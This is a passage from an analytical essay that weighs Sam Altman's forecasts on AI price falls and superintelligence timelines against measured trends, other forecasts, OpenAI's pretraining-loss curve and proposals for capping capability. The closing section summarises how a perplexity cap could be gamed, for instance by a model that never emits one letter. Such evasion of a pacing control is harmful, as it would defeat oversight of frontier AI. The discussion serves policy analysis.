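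GPT-4o mini also doesn't quite match GPT-4's capability. In Epoch AI's data, it does much better than GPT-4 on hard competition mathematics and in blind comparisons by users, but scores lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which appeared four days before Altman's post, supports his rule much better than the example he chose. It scored 88 on MMLU, against GPT-4's 86, at a blended price of $0.18. The price of that capability had therefore fallen roughly 200-fold in just under two years, or about 17-fold a year.

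### What the measurements found

A month after the post, Epoch AI published the first broad measurement of these price falls. It chose several scores on each of six benchmarks and tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached each score. Prices had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score, which puts Altman's tenfold near the bottom of the range. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year.

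Those numbers were probably too high. They are prices per token, and newer reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, so an answer can be expensive even when each token is cheap. Cheap models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in use, particularly when test questions have leaked into their training data. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges both problems and puts the overall trend at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

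*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoided the first problem by measuring the cost of running a whole test. It multiplied the tokens each model used by the cheapest available price, and kept only models that no earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on graduate-level science questions, 11.7-fold on competition mathematics and 4.7-fold on software repairs. The 90 percent intervals are wide. The interval for mathematics runs from about 5-fold to 26-fold, and the one for software includes the possibility that the cost did not fall.

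The average also combines very different rates for different levels of capability. On the science questions, the price of achieving the best scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold, hardly faster than Moore's law. A single yearly rate for "a given level of AI" is therefore a simplification.

The two newest measurements of yearly price falls differ sharply. In September 2026 Epoch AI published an article by David Roodman and Lynette Bye that put the fall at 13-fold a year. The underlying estimate covers the period since 2023 and measures the cost of finishing tasks, with different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, November 2026) found that quality-adjusted prices per token fell only about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. Different ways of handling errors in the capability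 scores give yearly falls of between 1.4-fold and 2.4-fold. The paper's main index did not fall from January to July 2026.

Much of the gap arises because the studies measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to do a task, which is closer to what Altman described. Zhu built a price index of the kind a statistics office might use. It covers everything for sale, including many models that a buyer seeking the lowest price would not choose, and gives each listing equal weight whether or not anyone buys it. When he weighted 56 models by their use on one marketplace in 2025, the estimated fall was more than 20-fold a year, with a very wide margin of error.

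Some disagreement remains, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest listing above two fixed levels of capability, which is much closer to Altman's measure, and found falls of only 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold a year. Prices per token can miss part of the saving, because a newer model sometimes needs fewer tokens for the same task. In one of Epoch AI's examples, scoring about 27 percent on the hard mathematics test FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Each token of the later model cost about three times as much, but the total cost fell about threefold. Zhu's figures per completed task are too sparse to show whether such savings are typical.

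The price of reaching a given score did fall about tenfold a year on some tests, so Altman's rule holds if read loosely. It does not hold if it means that prices fall that fast every year and on nearly all tests. For 2024 and 2025, a yearly fall of 5- to 10-fold is a safer summary than tenfold. Zhu found flat prices in the first half of 2026, which is a reason for caution about extending the rule through that year.

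### Why bills can rise anyway

Customers who want the best available model have not seen these savings. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Newer models are often larger, and they use far more tokens per task. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much computation, that answer costs ten times as much. On the science questions, roughly half of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending.

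List prices have not fallen much either. A new model usually launches at about the price of the one it surpasses, so buyers get more capability for the same money and save only if they settle for last year's capability. The average list price in Zhu's data rose about 7 percent a year. Du found no steady fall in the prices of the most expensive models, partly because companies charge heavily for reasoning. Even an old model can become more expensive when its cheapest provider stops offering it.

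Altman wrote that lower prices "lead to much more use", and OpenAI is an extreme case. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

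## Superintelligence in a few thousand days, beside other forecasts

Altman's superintelligence forecast will probably remain unresolved for years, because "a few thousand days" could mean a wide range of dates. Counted from 23 September 2024, when he published *The Intelligence Age*, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 5,000 in June 2038. About 800 had passed by 6 December 2026. A window from 2030 to 2038 is a fair reading, but Altman added that it might take longer, so the forecast has no firm end date.

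Early coverage made the forecast sound more aggressive than it was. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* converted a thousand days to about 2.7 years and called this much sooner than the five years most experts gave. But the forecast was "a few thousand days", and even 2,000 days is about five and a half years, slightly longer than the experts' five.

Altman also gave no test for when superintelligence has arrived. This year's results in mathematics are a start under a loose reading of the term. The strict reading, which covers nearly all intellectual work, will be hard to judge, for reasons Pachocki (2026) gives in *An Alien Mind*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects it to get harder to tell how capable AI is as it passes people at one skill after another. He also acknowledges that current training methods mostly improve abilities that are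 easy to measure. An AI could therefore beat experts on every existing test and still be poor at work that nobody knows how to score, so people may argue for years about whether superintelligence has arrived.

### How Altman's own dates moved

In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman predicted that within five years, computer programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice. Within ten years, they would do assembly-line work and perhaps become companions. In the decades after that, they would make new scientific discoveries.

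The five-year milestone was met on time, setting aside the quality of the advice. The ten-year milestone isn't due until March 2031. But the predicted order was wrong, since AI disproved the unit distance conjecture before general-purpose robots were common in factories. Altman had dropped that order in his April 2022 post about DALL·E 2. The error also counts against the theory that he exaggerates how soon advances will come in order to raise money, because discovery came earlier than he had predicted.

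Altman gave his next date in May 2023, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which he wrote with his fellow co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They thought it "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Ten years from then is May 2033, five months after the 3,000th day from the September 2024 post. "A few thousand days" therefore mostly restated the 2023 date in a more startling unit, though Glenn Lockwood, who keeps a running list of such predictions, describes it as a shortening of Altman's estimate.

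After that, his tone changed more than his dates did. In June 2025 he wrote that the takeoff had started and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, but he didn't say how close. He came nearest to a firm date in an interview covered by Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, where he said he would be very surprised if 2030 came without extraordinarily capable models that do things people cannot. That year matches the 2,000-day end of the window, but building such models is much easier than building superintelligence, and existing models arguably do things people cannot already.

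In April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote more cautiously in *Our principles* that a good outcome "is not guaranteed". TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* compared this with the June 2025 post and concluded that the AGI takeoff had not begun. This conclusion reads too much into a statement of company values, which did not need a timetable. By July, Altman was saying that people were already "in the singularity".

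In August, Altman told TIME that OpenAI was "not quite yet" at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year (quoted in Lockwood). On a podcast released on 6 December, he said that people in San Francisco were right to think "we are on the eve of the singularity". In *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, Stanciuc (2026) defines the singularity as the point where AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it.

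The July and December remarks conflict if taken literally, since the singularity can't have begun by July and still be about to begin in December. Altman uses "singularity" for a mood more than for an event, so neither remark is much use as a forecast. The August remark has a deadline, 31 December 2026, but Altman is the only judge of whether it is met, the system may never be released, and a year earlier he had called AGI "not a super-useful term". None of these statements contradicts "a few thousand days", since AGI could arrive in 2026 and superintelligence in the early 2030s. But someone who believes the singularity is about to start presumably expects superintelligence before 2032, so Altman has probably shortened his estimate without publishing a new one.

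### Earlier and later forecasters

A month after *The Intelligence Age*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what he calls powerful AI. Lockwood lists it as an expectation of superintelligence "as early as 2026", but Amodei wrote only that powerful AI could come that early and could also take much longer.

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario of AI development that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published in April 2025. They have since graded and revised it in public, which Altman has never done with his own forecasts. Their latest revision is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

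*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in late 2023, is the last large survey of AI researchers in general. It is now mainly of historical interest, because the respondents had seen GPT-4 but nothing later.

| Forecast | Made | Event | Date given | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 researchers | Late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 50 percent |
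| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence, with no test | About 2030 to 2038, or later | "Possible" |
| Amodei | October 2024 | AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | As early as 2026 | "Could" |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superintelligence | During 2027 | None; one detailed scenario |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | An AI researcher that could replace a company's whole human research staff | 2027 | "Likely", without a deliberate slowdown |

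Altman's forecast falls between those of *AI 2027* and the surveyed researchers. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives between his 830th and 1,194th day, so if the scenario is right, his forecast was much too late. The researchers' date of 2047 is more than 8,000 days after his starting point, well past "a few" thousand. But the survey also shows how unreliable such dates are. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every occupation instead of every task, which is almost the same event, the date for a 50 percent chance moved from 2047 to 2116.

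The dates in *AI 2027* were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of his co-authors. The group's estimates have swung considerably since. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff they had placed in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly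 earlier again.

The November revision was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, still gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027. They changed their minds because METR estimated in October that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. They calculate that AI now speeds up progress about 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the scenario.

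That relies heavily on one estimate, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the group's own grades, in which benchmark scores lagged behind the scenario. Both can be true, because a company can speed up its research before the results show in benchmarks, but the benchmark scores should then catch up within months. If they don't, the November revision was probably a mistake.

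A superhuman AI researcher is also not yet a superintelligence. The group expects the first to lead quickly to the second through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Pachocki wrote in September that he, too, strongly expects progress to continue at its present speed into that stage. People who doubt that superintelligence would follow so quickly can accept the 2027 date and still think Altman's forecast is about right.

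In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They and Altman could both be right, because his forecast was about when superintelligence would exist, and a laboratory could have one in 2031 while hospitals and ministries went on much as before.

### The pretraining figures

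Since November there has been a new kind of trend evidence, from inside OpenAI. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. He considers this the key to understanding the progress of AI. The measure is simple to compute, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains. Give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the word that actually follows, say "chocolate". Do this for every token in a text, take the natural logarithm of each probability, average them and reverse the sign:

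L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token. *L* is the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Perplexity is e^L, and the typical probability per token is e^(−L).

OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own private code, which it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The article also reports that Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent and the mathematical model gave it 47 percent, while the range Pachocki describes starts at about 50 percent. Apparently ten percentage points separate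 a chatbot that struggled with school algebra from a system that solves open problems, although much of the difference in ability came from later training.

The recent change of speed alarmed people. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the models OpenAI had released. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 into the next window would take roughly three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one. Pachocki adds that a similar "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is "conceivable" as soon as 2027, which is about as weak a claim as Altman's "possible".

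Several people have objected to reading much into the curve. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI trends, is concerned that its shape is an artefact of the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test text is small. The newer models may also split text into different tokens from GPT-4's, which would change the score. The steep part of the curve covers less than a year.

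An objection from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, seems more damaging. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good results. In his example, reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. The loss also barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became much more useful. Because the models improved so much while the curve was flat, a steep curve now is weak evidence of equally steep progress.

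No one knows what level of loss would amount to superintelligence, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki himself lists an "unknown floor" among the measure's problems. Even a perfect reader could not predict all of a text, so the loss must stop falling somewhere above zero, and that point could be near or far.

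Broader measures also show progress speeding up, but less dramatically. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before, with the pace changing in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, whose scores rise two to three times as fast as those of other models. This looks more like a step up to a new steady rate than self-reinforcing acceleration.

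Whether AI progress will start to accelerate itself depends on how much AI helps the people who build it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd judged the help noticeable but probably too small to cause a large acceleration. He was writing before Epoch AI had scored Anthropic's Mythos model, and METR's October estimate strongly suggests that the help has since grown. Patel and Han (2026) raise a different doubt in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with each year's recipes and public data from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs had made it only 3.7 times more efficient. If the same holds for large models, an AI that invents better designs would speed up progress less than expected, unless it is just as good at finding and making data. Their largest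 runs were tiny compared with those of the leading laboratories, so the result is at most a hint about large models.

The trend makes the early end of Altman's window more plausible than it was in 2024. It gives no good reason to favor 2027 over 2030, because every argument for 2027 assumes that the pattern in a few months of unusual data will continue.

### A forecaster who can delay the event

Altman can influence when superintelligence arrives because he runs one of the few companies that could build it. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their statement that they would "rather never build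 superintelligence" than lose human control of the future. On the December podcast, Altman called himself a natural accelerationist who had come to this view with regret.

Altman's 2023 post on governance had already suggested that laboratories might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. The new proposal affects his forecast more directly, because under a tight enough limit on how far AI may exceed people, superintelligence in the strict sense would never arrive, however good the technology became.

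The delays so far are small. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Six weeks is about 1.4 percent of 3,000 days. To move the date noticeably, the laboratories would have to agree on a limit and keep to it for years.

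Pachocki has proposed a way to do this, in which laboratories would agree on levels of loss, among other measurements, and would not cross the first level until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan replied that each company measures loss on its own code, so the numbers can't be compared, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. In a short commentary on Altman and Brockman's post, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

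Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a cap but doubt that it would work by itself. Companies could cheat, for example with a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Even honest companies would keep finding better methods during the cap, and could use them all at once when it was lifted to return close to the old trend. A year-long cap might therefore delay superintelligence by only a few months. Larsen and his colleagues also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the cap would come too late.

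Lifland and colleagues made their 2027 forecast conditional on no substantial slowdown. Altman's forecast had no such condition, but he could cite his call for limits as an excuse if 2038 passes without superintelligence. The forecast should still count as a miss unless an agreed limit stopped a company from training a model it was otherwise ready to build.
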